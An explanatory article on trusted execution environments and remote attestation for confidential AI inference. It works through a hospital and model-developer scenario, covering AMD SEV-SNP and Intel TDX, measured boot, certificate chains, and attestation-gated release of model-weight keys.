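# Remote attestation of trusted execution environments, and why large AI workloads depend on new hardware

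## What a trusted execution environment protects, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what code and hardware are running, and a distant party checks it before sending anything secret. Together, TEEs and remote attestation let people run sensitive work on machines that belong to someone else, which the industry calls confidential computing.

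A hospital may want a large language model to summarise patient records, but the model needs more computing power than the hospital owns, so it has to run on a machine rented from a cloud company. Another firm developed the model and wants to protect its weights. These are the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone who copies them has the model. The hospital and the developer are both data owners, and each needs to keep its data secret from the operator of a machine that neither controls. The operator here means the cloud company, its staff, and anyone who has broken into the software that runs the machine.

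Theft could cause large losses for both model owners and the people whose data is stolen. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training and fine-tuning a model at tens of millions of dollars. Running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one, and a thief who takes the weights can strip out the model's safety measures, as elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. *Confidential LLM Inference* also describes how stolen health records might end up in the training data of someone else's model, from which strangers could extract names, addresses and medical histories through ordinary queries.

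### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

The hospital can encrypt its records on disk and as they cross the network. But a processor can normally compute only on unencrypted data, so the program decrypts the records into memory before working on them. Security engineers call data in this state "in use".

While the model is answering, memory holds the records, the weights and intermediate results computed from the conversation. A language model produces its answer one short piece of text at a time, and the program stores these results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each piece. This store is called the key-value cache (the keys have nothing to do with encryption). Because it is derived from the hospital's text, it needs the same protection. Most of the arithmetic takes place on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of calculations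 in parallel. A GPU usually has its own memory, which a TEE on the main processor does not automatically cover.

Several layers of software on the rented machine can normally read its memory. The most powerful is the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. Cloud companies restrain their own staff with background checks and access audits, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that these administrative controls don't change what the hypervisor can access. Arm, which designs processors, says its own TEE aims to prevent providers from accessing customer data, rather than relying on them to choose not to.

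Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, expects it to be the long-term answer (*Confidential computing*, 2025), but for now it is far too slow. Chrapek and colleagues report that it can multiply running time and data size by up to 10,000, so that even small image classifiers take minutes. Homomorphic encryption also gives the hospital no assurance that the cloud company performed the right calculation, which is another reason for the interest in hardware.

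### Confidentiality, integrity and attestation

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the industry's common definition of a TEE. It requires some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use, and cannot change the code. The unauthorised parties include the host's operating system and hypervisor, its administrators, and the owner of the infrastructure. Attestation is optional for a TEE under this definition, although the consortium requires it for confidential computing. Asad and colleagues instead group the guarantees as confidentiality, integrity and attestation. Their grouping suits the hospital better, because the hospital will never see the TEE and would get little value from one it could not verify.

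AMD's SEV-SNP, the subject of Asad and colleagues' primer, keeps a virtual machine's memory confidential by encrypting it. A small security processor on the chip generates a separate key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit through which data passes between the processor and the memory chips. Data is encrypted only while it is outside the processor. The hypervisor never holds the key, so someone who uses the hypervisor to dump the virtual machine's memory gets ciphertext.

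Encryption alone does not protect the integrity of memory, and AMD took longer to add that protection. The hypervisor maps each address that a virtual machine uses to a physical page of memory. An attacker who controls the hypervisor could save a copy of an encrypted page, wait for the virtual machine to update the page, and then restore the old copy without decrypting anything. If the page held the hospital's list of staff who may query the records, an employee removed from the list that morning would be back on it.

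SEV-SNP counters this with a table that records, for every four-kilobyte page of memory, which virtual machine owns the page and at what address it belongs. The processor checks the table whenever a virtual machine accesses its private memory or the hypervisor tries to write there. The hypervisor can still assign a different page to the same address, but the hardware then marks the new page as not yet accepted, and the virtual machine's next access to it causes a fault. Correctly written software stops at that point, because accepting the new page would let the attacker switch between it and the old one at will.

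These mechanisms reduce the hospital's trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary rented machine, this includes the processor, the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and everything inside the virtual machine. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the goal as reducing this base to the hardware and the software inside the TEE. The hospital must still trust the chip's manufacturer. Asad and colleagues describe the result as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

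### One program or a whole virtual machine

Chip makers have drawn the boundary of the protected area in two places. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), released in 2015, put it around part of a single program. The developer places the sensitive part of the application in an enclave, a protected region of memory, while the rest runs outside and handles files and network traffic. The enclave contains little code, so there is little to trust or review.

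The first version of SGX had too little protected memory for large AI models. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* that it had about 128 megabytes, shared among all the enclaves on the machine. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes, over a hundred times as much. Later server chips removed that obstacle, and Chrapek and colleagues ran models of up to 70 billion weights inside SGX. (Intel announced in 2022 that it would drop SGX from personal computers and keep it on its Xeon server processors.) Adapting software to SGX still takes effort. Chrapek and colleagues used a compatibility layer to avoid rewriting their programs, but found it troublesome with complex workloads. ANSSI adds that enclaves of this kind lack GPU support.

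A confidential virtual machine puts the boundary around an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, and encrypts its memory so that the host can't read it. Existing applications run in it without changes. AMD announced the first such design, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in 2016. SEV encrypted memory, but the hypervisor could still read the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on, whenever control passed to it. A 2017 extension encrypted the registers too. SEV-SNP added the page checks in 2020, and AMD has included it in its server processors since the third EPYC generation.

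Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) dates its introduction to May 2021, and Michaud and colleagues date its appearance on fourth-generation Xeon processors to 2023. Arm also introduced its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) in 2021, but cloud companies were slower to adopt it. Microsoft built CCA into its Cobalt 200 processor, and Nori announced in *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (November 2026) that customers could rent virtual machines on that chip. Customers can rent a confidential virtual machine on a processor with CCA only if the cloud company offers one.

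A confidential virtual machine requires customers to trust more code than an enclave does, because its trusted computing base includes a complete operating system, with any flaws it has. ANSSI warns that it often also includes code from the cloud company that customers typically cannot control, such as the firmware that starts the virtual machine. Michaud and colleagues judge enclaves the more secure design but observe that virtual machines prevailed in the cloud because they are easier to use. For the hospital, whose model depends on a large body of existing software and on GPUs, the confidential virtual machine is the realistic choice.

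### What the operator can still do

Designers of TEEs plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has complete control of the hypervisor. According to Asad and colleagues, such an attacker can read and write any of the host's memory, change how addresses map to physical pages, interrupt the virtual machine at chosen moments, pause it or copy its state, and control the devices it appears to be using. These powers are enough to completely compromise an ordinary virtual machine, but SEV-SNP should make most of them ineffective.

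A trusted execution environment does not guarantee availability. The operator schedules the virtual machine and controls the electricity, so it can withhold computing resources or shut the machine down at any time. A hospital that cannot tolerate an outage needs a second provider or a spare system.

A TEE also does not make the program inside it safe. An attacker who finds a bug in the model's serving software can exploit it by sending a malicious request, as on any other server. The hospital has another reason for concern because the developer is likely to supply that software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists two dangers that the hardware does not address: a malicious software image from the model provider, and an application that logs what users send to it. The TEE can stop the cloud company from reading patient records in memory, but it does not stop the program inside it from copying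 those records into a log. NVIDIA proposes that the parties agree beforehand on the exact build of the software, the network connections it may open and the rules for logging. It says that demanding deployments may still need a source code review or an outside audit.

Information can also leak through side channels, which are observable effects of a computation such as its timing or power use. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that performs an extra step for every 1 in a secret key and skips it for every 0. Someone who measures the processor's power use closely enough can work out the key without seeing the memory. The programmer can close this leak by adding a dummy step for each 0, but only after someone has noticed it.

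AMD's threat model also excludes invasive physical attacks on the running machine. The company that runs the hypervisor usually runs the building too, so the hospital has to rely on that company to keep people with probes away from the circuit boards, even though it does not trust the company to manage the software.

Official advice differs on how far to rely on TEEs. NCSC sees no technical security reason to avoid them, and in May 2025 it called many of the known side-channel attacks theoretical. In October 2025, ANSSI recommended confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence but advised customers not to rely on them if the provider may be hostile. Both agencies would advise the hospital to switch the feature on. For the harder case of a targeted attack by the operator, ANSSI's caution seems the better guide, because researchers have regularly circumvented these products' protections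 in the ten years they have existed.

### What isolation cannot settle

Even if the hardware works, the hospital has only a network connection to a machine it cannot inspect. A dishonest operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and describe it as a confidential one, or start a genuine TEE and load an altered program that forwards every record to an outside server. The operator can alter the program because the host copies the initial software into memory, and that software arrives unencrypted. For the same reason, the developer cannot include the weights in readable form with the program. They have to stay encrypted, and the key has to arrive later, after some kind of check.

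The check relies on a few standard cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint (384 bits in the version AMD uses). Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one. A hash can therefore identify a program exactly, but it doesn't show whether the program is any good.

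A digital signature shows who issued a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and the message unchanged. The recipient also needs to know whose public key it is, which a certificate states: it is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. The key that signs one certificate can have a certificate of its own, so a recipient who already trusts a chip maker's public key can follow a chain of certificates from that key to a single processor.

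All of these tools work on data that anyone can copy and send. But the hospital needs a way to establish, from a distance, that a physical machine in someone else's building has a real TEE and that the promised code is running inside it.

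## How a chip produces an attestation report

The hospital's proof has to start from something the operator cannot copy. Chip makers therefore give each processor a secret number at the factory by permanently altering tiny fuses in the silicon. The operator's software cannot read this number. The processor derives signing keys from it and later uses one of them to sign the attestation report, which is the statement the hospital will check. Every later check relies on the processor and its secret, which together are called the root of trust.

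### From the fused secret to a signing key

Intel fuses two secrets, a root provisioning key and a root seal key, into each processor, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of TDX and NVIDIA GPUs on Google's cloud by the security firm CENSUS. Intel keeps a copy of the provisioning key so it can later recognise the processor as genuine. It keeps no copy of the seal key, so data encrypted under a key derived from it can be read only on the same chip. The fuses store both secrets encrypted with a key that all processors of the same design share.

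The processor derives keys by passing a fused secret through a one-way function, along with other inputs such as the identity of the program that asked for the key. It never signs with the secret itself. Different inputs give unrelated keys, and someone who steals a derived key cannot recover the secret from it.

AMD includes the version of the chip's firmware (the manufacturer's own software for the chip) among the inputs because of a weakness in the first generations of SEV. In those generations, according to enclaive's *tcb versioning*, the security processor simply reported its own version number. An operator could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the signing key, and then forge reports with any version number.

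With SEV-SNP, every piece of firmware has a security version number, which AMD raises when it fixes a vulnerability. The numbers cover the security processor's bootloader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode (low-level instructions inside the main processor that AMD can update). AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists a fifth component for the newest generation of chips it covers. The chip combines these numbers with its fused secret to produce the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), a private signing key unique to that chip and combination of versions.

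Repeated hashing keeps old firmware from obtaining the keys of newer firmware. Suppose there were only one version number, with a maximum of 127. The chip would give version 127 of the firmware a secret seed unchanged. It would hash the seed 106 times before giving it to version 21, and 107 times for version 20. Version 21 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 20, which it may need if a virtual machine encrypted data under the older key before the update. Version 20 would have to undo a hash to get the value for version 21, which nobody knows how to do.

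The operator still has some control over which firmware version appears in the report. AMD's specification lets the hypervisor choose a version older than the installed one for signing, but never a newer one. This gives customers time to fetch certificates for the new key. The operator can also install new firmware provisionally and return to the old version if something goes wrong, so the report lists both the current version and the committed version, to which the operator can still return.

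When someone finds a flaw, these numbers can show whether a machine has the fix. Google researchers reported that an attacker might be able to remove SEV's protection from a confidential virtual machine by loading malicious microcode. AMD issued a fix and said that a virtual machine can use its attestation report to confirm that the fix is in place. AMD's bulletin on a different flaw, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, lists the version value to look for in a report.

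### Measured boot

The idea of keeping a tamper-resistant record of software as it loads predates the TEE. In the early 2000s the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, standardised the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is usually separate from the main processor. It contains registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. In measured boot, each stage of start-up hashes the next stage, adds the hash to a register, and then runs the next stage.

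Code has to be hashed before it runs because, once running, it could report a false hash for itself. A tampered bootloader, for example, could record the hash of the approved operating system kernel and then start a different one, but the firmware would already have recorded the tampered bootloader's hash.

On an ordinary server, the TPM measures the host's software, including the hypervisor, but does not isolate a virtual machine from that software. The hospital would learn which hypervisor was running but would still have to trust it. Confidential virtual machines use the TPM's method of measuring software but start the record inside the protected area.

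No earlier software inside the virtual machine can measure the first code that runs there, so the platform has to do it. On AMD's chips, the hypervisor supplies the initial contents of memory one page at a time. The security processor adds each page to a running hash called the launch digest, which starts at zero. In simplified form, with || meaning that two pieces of data are joined end to end, the rule is:

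new digest = H(old digest || H(page contents) || page type || permissions || address)

H is the hash function, here SHA-384. A four-megabyte firmware image fills 1,024 pages, so hashing it takes 1,024 updates. The hash includes each page's address, so the hypervisor cannot load pages at the wrong addresses without changing the digest. The digest also covers the starting values of the processor's registers, which determine where execution begins. Once the security processor finalizes the digest, the hypervisor may start the virtual machine.

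Intel gives this job to the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor and manages confidential virtual machines. The module records the initial memory contents in a value called MRTD. It also gives each virtual machine four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, to record what loads afterwards. CENSUS compares these registers to those of a TPM.

#### The update rule, worked through

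The runtime registers start at zero, as enclaive's *Attestation Report* explains, and software inside the virtual machine can change one only by asking the TDX module to extend it:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

Suppose that the hospital's virtual machine loads a kernel, then a set of network rules that block connections to unapproved servers, and then the program that runs the language model. If all three go into one register, its successive values are:

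- R1 = H(0 || H(kernel))
- R2 = H(R1 || H(network rules))
- R3 = H(R2 || H(model server))

Anyone with copies of the three files can calculate R3 in advance. Suppose the operator changes the network rules to allow one extra connection. R1 stays the same, but the altered rules have a different hash, so R2 changes. R3 also changes, even though the model server is identical, because R2 is one of its inputs.

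Reordering the components has the same effect. If the model server loads before the network rules, the final value is H(H(R1 || H(model server)) || H(network rules)). The three files are unchanged, but the inputs to the last two hashes are different, so the result differs too. The hospital would want to notice this, since the model server would have run for a while without network restrictions.

Malicious software that has already entered the record might try to restore the approved value. The TDX module has no command for writing a chosen value to a register, so the software would have to extend the register with some value x such that H(current value || x) equals the approved R3. The best known way to find such an x is to try inputs, which would take around 2^384 attempts with a 384-bit hash. Restarting the virtual machine resets the registers to zero, but it also clears the malicious software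 from memory, and measurement begins again with the first page of firmware.

#### The rule in practice

Phala, a company that hosts applications in TEEs, uses this rule for RTMR3, according to its documentation, *attestation fields*. It extends the register with the hash of an application's configuration, an identifier for the running copy, and the identity of the service that supplies the application's keys. Intel's firmware for the virtual machine fills the earlier registers, with configuration data in RTMR0 and the kernel, its start-up options and its initial file system in RTMR1.

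CENSUS tested how well an outsider can predict these values. Its engineers took a public Ubuntu 24.04 image, packed the kernel, start-up options and initial file system into a single file, and ran it on a confidential virtual machine at Google. They matched RTMR1 exactly. They did not calculate RTMR0 beforehand, because it depends on details that vary during start-up. They reproduced MRTD with a tool from Google, but could not inspect part of the firmware's source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the machine started with Google's standard firmware, but cannot see everything that the firmware does.

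### What the report contains

The virtual machine can request a report at any time after launch. Intel calls the signed version a quote and gives its layout in the documentation for its quoting library. All but one of the fields that matter most to a data owner have close equivalents in AMD's report.

| Content | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD, 384 bits | MEASUREMENT, 384 bits |
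| Runtime registers | RTMR0 to RTMR3, 384 bits each | None |
| Firmware security version | TEE_TCB_SVN, 16 one-byte values, plus a hash of the TDX module | Four or five version numbers, listed for the current, committed, reported and launch-time firmware |
| Debug flag | One bit in the virtual machine's attributes | One bit in the virtual machine's policy |
| Free field | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
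| Signing key | The quoting enclave's attestation key | The VCEK, or a key issued to the cloud provider |

The debug flag needs its own field because the launch measurement does not reveal it. A developer can start a virtual machine in debug mode to look for faults, and on Intel's chips the host can then access the virtual machine's private memory and processor state. If an operator loaded the approved code in this mode, the launch measurement would still match. Intel's documentation therefore treats a virtual machine as untrusted if the flag is on. AMD includes the flag in a policy fixed at launch, which also covers settings such as whether the virtual machine may move to another computer.

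The virtual machine can put any 64 bytes in the report's free field, and the signature covers them. It might use a random challenge from the data owner to tie the report to one request, or the hash of a public key to tie it to one connection. AMD's October 2024 revision also allowed the host to request a report on a virtual machine. In that case, the firmware fills the free field with zeros and marks the report as the host's, so the operator cannot use these reports to sign data it chooses.

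AMD's report has no runtime registers. Its launch measurement often covers little more than the virtual machine's firmware, and the hospital also needs to know which kernel and model server ran next. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes one solution, a software TPM that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, where the cloud provider cannot alter it. This virtual TPM keeps the registers for measured boot, and the hospital can verify the virtual TPM through the AMD report.

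This works only if the operating system cannot impersonate the virtual TPM. SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (the most powerful) to 3. Each report includes a privilege level, and software can request a report only for its own level or a less privileged one. If the virtual TPM runs at level 0 and the operating system at level 2, the operating system cannot obtain a report marked with level 0. The drawback of this design is a larger trusted computing base, since a bug in the virtual TPM could falsify the record of everything that loads after it.

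AMD also lets a virtual machine's owner request a check before launch. The owner signs a block of data that includes the expected launch digest, and the hypervisor passes it to the security processor. The security processor compares the expected digest with the one it calculated, checks the signature, and includes a hash of the owner's public key in later reports. A data owner who finds that hash in a report knows the machine went through this check.

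### Who signs the report

The virtual machine and the security processor on an AMD chip have to communicate through the hypervisor, which neither should trust. At launch, the security processor places a set of secret keys in the virtual machine's encrypted memory. The virtual machine encrypts its request for a report with one of these keys, and the hypervisor passes it to the security processor. The security processor fills in the measurement and the other fields, signs the report with the VCEK, and sends it back encrypted.

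Intel takes more steps:

1. The virtual machine asks the TDX module for a local report. Only the same physical machine can check it, so it is of no use to the hospital yet.
2. The host passes the local report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs in an SGX enclave outside the virtual machine.
3. The quoting enclave signs the contents with its attestation key and returns the finished quote.

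CENSUS traces the attestation key to the root seal key, the secret that Intel does not keep, so Intel needs another way to vouch for the attestation key. According to Intel, the quoting enclave sends the public half of the attestation key to a second enclave for certification, along with its own local report containing a hash of that public key. The second enclave signs with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel issues a processor-specific certificate for the PCK.

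TDX protects whole virtual machines but depends on enclaves, an arrangement it inherited from SGX. Enclaves on the same SGX chip could check each other's reports quickly, using a shared secret inside the processor, but this method doesn't work over a network. Intel left the slower public-key signature to one dedicated enclave, which it could update without changing the silicon. The first SGX signatures concealed which processor in a large group had signed, and customers had to send them to Intel for checking. Intel later added ordinary signatures that customers could check themselves with Intel's certificates, and TDX uses those.

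Intel has begun to replace the quoting enclave. The Linux patch series *[PATCH v2 00/17] Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*, from June 2026, lets the TDX module produce quotes itself. DICE is another Trusted Computing Group standard, in which each layer of firmware receives a secret derived from the layer below and from a measurement of its own code. Fang (2026), in *[PATCH 04/15] x86/virt/tdx*, confirmed that machines without the extension can fall back on the SGX method, so data owners will probably have to handle both kinds of quote for some time.

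#### The certificate chains

For Intel, the chain of certificates runs as follows:

Intel root certificate → intermediate certificate → PCK certificate → attestation key → quote

The quote normally includes the certificates, so the hospital needs only a trustworthy copy of Intel's root certificate. The PCK certificate contains security version numbers for the processor, in addition to those that the quote lists for TDX.

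AMD's chain is a step shorter:

AMD Root Key → AMD SEV Key → VCEK → report

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a public server that issues the certificates. Each request includes the chip's identifier and a set of firmware version numbers, and the certificate contains both. A report from outdated firmware therefore fails verification against a certificate for the latest version, because the public key in that certificate doesn't match the signature. Each processor generation has its own root key. The root and intermediate certificates last 25 years, and a VCEK certificate lasts seven.

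AMD's server creates each VCEK certificate on request, even for firmware versions that do not exist yet, so that customers can prepare for an update. This implies that AMD holds enough information to work out any chip's keys. Intel is in a similar position because it has a copy of the root provisioning key. The hospital can verify everything below the root certificate, but it has to trust that each manufacturer guards these secrets and issues certificates only for genuine chips.

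A cloud provider may not want its customers to fetch a separate certificate for every processor. AMD therefore also offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), derived from a secret that AMD keeps for each participating provider. AMD encrypts the key material for a particular chip, and the provider loads it onto that chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a separate intermediate certificate for these keys under the same AMD root. A VLEK signature identifies the cloud provider, whereas a VCEK signature identifies a single chip. The report shows which kind of key signed it.

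### What the report leaves out

A report covers only what has been hashed, and much of what the hospital cares about arrives after launch. The model's weights, for example, reach the virtual machine after launch, so two machines with the same software and different weights would produce the same launch measurement. The software can record the weights by hashing them and extending a runtime register with the result before it uses them, but the hospital has to check that the approved program does this.

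AMD also lets the hypervisor load some pages of initial memory whose addresses and types go into the launch digest but whose contents do not. These pages are convenient for settings that differ between machines, but the software has to treat anything it reads from them as potentially hostile.

The launch measurement does not change while the program runs. An attacker who exploits code already in memory can take over a virtual machine a week after it started correctly, and the machine can still obtain a report with the approved value. Runtime registers help only if trustworthy software extends them when something new loads.

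Many companies manage their virtual machines with Kubernetes, a system for deploying software across many computers. Its administrators can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and look at the data there without exploiting a bug, according to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). The boot measurements would still match. *ENCLAVEX* adds a kernel component that hashes the AI application itself, and a key service that releases secrets only to an application with the right hash. It also disables the kernel's functions for dumping memory. These measures make the data considerably safer, but a hash of the application still doesn't show the hospital what the application is doing with its data at that moment.

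A matching measurement does not show that the model is any good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for public agencies that use language models to help assess funding applications. An auditor could confirm which model and scoring rules processed an application, and that nobody altered the result afterwards. Bicakci leaves it to separate audits and human reviewers to judge whether the score was fair.

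Neither format has a field for the machine's location. AMD's report can include a chip identifier, which the operator may hide, and Intel's quote has a similar identifier for the platform. The hospital can use these to tell that two reports came from the same machine, but not which building or country it is in. A VLEK signature identifies the cloud provider, but the provider may have data centres on several continents. If the law requires patient records to stay in one country, the hospital needs other evidence, such as a trustworthy list of which chips the provider installed where. It would also want that evidence for security, because a processor on an attacker's workbench can sign the same report as one in a guarded data centre.

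## How a data owner checks the report and releases a secret

An attestation report is useful only if someone checks it, and the secret must stay out of the operator's reach until the check succeeds. The hospital's case involves two secrets. The developer has encrypted the model's weights and keeps the decryption key, which the virtual machine needs once, at start-up. The hospital keeps the patient records and sends them over a network connection throughout the day. Both owners rely on the same kind of report, but the hospital's open connection gives an attacker more opportunities.

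### The roles in RFC 9334

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, publishes a common vocabulary for remote attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The RFC defines roles and the messages that pass between them, and leaves the exact protocol to others. Five of the roles are relevant to this section.

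| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The confidential virtual machine, with the chip that signs its report |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | A program that the data owner trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The developer's key broker, or the hospital's own software |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | AMD or Intel, through certificates |
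| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved code should produce | Whoever built each piece of software |

One organisation can hold several roles. AMD, for example, endorses its chips and also knows which firmware versions are current. A data owner can run the verifier and the key broker as a single program.

The report can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the virtual machine sends its report to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the virtual machine sends its report to the verifier first and receives a signed result that it can show to many relying parties. This avoids a new verification for each relying party, but the result may be out of date by the time it is shown, so each relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

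The choice of verifier matters more than the route. If the hospital accepts results from a verifier that the cloud company runs, the company can approve any machine it likes. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can require attestation from the verifier too. For example, in the ENCLAVEX system of Schambach and colleagues, one service acts as both verifier and key broker inside its own TEE, and users attest that service before they give it their policies. Users still have to run the first check on a computer they already trust.

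### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the developer runs a key broker with a built-in verifier on its own premises. The virtual machine has started at the cloud company with the encrypted weights on its disk.

1. The key broker generates a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to the virtual machine. (RFC 9334 calls it a nonce.)
2. Software inside the TEE generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It calculates H(public key || challenge) and requests an attestation report with that hash in the free field.
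3. The virtual machine sends the signed report and the public key to the broker.
4. The verifier checks the signature and its certificates, the firmware version, the debug flag, the measurements and the hash in the free field.
5. If every check succeeds, the broker encrypts the weights' key to the public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights' key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights.

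The operator carries every one of these messages and may copy, delay or replace any of them.

The challenge prevents replay of old reports. Suppose the virtual machine produced a valid report in March, and in April the operator found a firmware flaw that exposed the matching private key. The chip maker then fixed the flaw. If the broker accepted old reports, the operator could send the one from March and decrypt the answer with the stolen key. A new challenge changes the expected hash, so the old report no longer matches. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, once sent the same challenge every time because its code contained a fixed value. According to Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, this exposed Keylime to replay by an attacker with full control of a monitored machine.

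Including the public key in the hash also stops the operator from substituting its own. If the free field contained only the challenge, the operator could pass the challenge to a genuine TEE, collect the report, and forward it with its own public key. The broker would then encrypt the weights' decryption key with the operator's public key, and the operator could read it. When the hash covers both values, the operator would need a different public key that produces the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one.

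The verifier has to recalculate this hash itself from the challenge it sent and the public key it received. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists an August 2026 advisory about Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on several owners' data inside TEEs. Its verifier could accept genuine AMD reports in which the free field was empty or missing, so nothing connected the report to the key at the other end. The advisory rated the flaw 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

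The verifier checks the signature and certificates to detect a fake TEE that the operator has written in software. It also sets a minimum firmware version, because a real chip may still run old firmware with a known flaw. The measurements show whether the code has been altered, and the debug flag shows whether the host can read the virtual machine's memory even though the virtual machine runs the approved code. Encryption in the fifth step keeps the operator from reading the key to the weights on its way into the TEE.

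An ordinary cloud system releases secrets on much weaker evidence. In Kubernetes, a program normally presents an account object as its identity, and a secrets broker returns whatever the policy allows for that identity. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that this broker trusts the control plane, the software that manages the whole cluster. In a rented data centre, the operator may well run that software. With attestation, the program's identity is established by evidence from the chip instead of the operator's claim.

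Large services also start and stop machines all day, and each new machine needs the same long-lived key, so the broker has to repeat the exchange many times. An attacker can start machines too. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated "reuse" attacks on several TEE frameworks that measured a program only at start-up. An attacker can launch a new copy of an approved program, so that the measurement matches, and then give it configuration that the measurement doesn't cover. ENCLAVEX reduces this risk by giving each virtual machine its own identifier in the policy and recording when that machine has passed attestation, so a second copy can't use the same identity.

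### Where reference values come from

The verifier can recognise the right measurement only if someone has supplied it beforehand. A confidential virtual machine contains software from several suppliers. The cloud company may provide the start-up firmware, a Linux distributor the kernel, and the model's developer the program that serves the model. With every release, each supplier has to publish either the measurements or the files from which others can calculate them.

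Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* argues that hardware for producing measurements is now almost everywhere, but the infrastructure for verifying them is missing. The IETF is working on a common file format for reference values and endorsements, called the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest. The draft's summary, in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to evaluate evidence itself, and assigns that job to verifiers supplied with trusted values.

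The hospital can't rely on a reference value from the operator, because the operator could add code that copies every record to another server and then publish the modified software's hash as the approved value. The report would still match.

The list of reference values also has to cover everything that can affect the data. Edgeless Systems makes Contrast, which runs Kubernetes applications inside confidential virtual machines and includes a tool that writes the policy for checking them. In August 2026 the company published an advisory because these policies failed to detect some substitutions of software images. Sardar and colleagues list the advisory as critical.

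### From a matching hash to trustworthy software

Even a complete and accurate list of hashes only identifies the software, so the hospital needs some other reason to believe that the software behaves well.

The data owner could read the source code or pay someone to do so. But the chip measures the compiled program, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, and compiling identical source code twice often produces different files. For instance, the compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or the build system may process files in a different order. An auditor who approves the source code then can't tell whether the measured program came from it.

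A reproducible build removes these differences. The developer publishes the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, and instructions that produce the same file, bit for bit, on any suitable computer. An auditor can read the code, build the program, calculate its measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report. If several auditors do this independently, a dishonest developer would have to fool or bribe all of them.

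The method fails wherever source code is missing, as it was for part of Google's firmware in CENSUS's test. A developer may also refuse to publish a server program that contains trade secrets. The developer can instead show the code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the hospital then has to trust the auditor.

Source inspection also misses flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing, a TEE system that handles AI requests from WhatsApp. According to *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, the reviewers did not find the relay attack that academic researchers later found in the system's design. The three work on Cocos AI, which had the same weakness.

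#### Public logs of approved software

Most hospitals won't rebuild a model server from source each week. They can still check that they are using the same build as everyone else if the developer enters each release in a public transparency log, a list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection.

A transparency log usually uses a tree of hashes. The log's operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single root hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the hospital uses these to recompute the root hash. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Similar proofs show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

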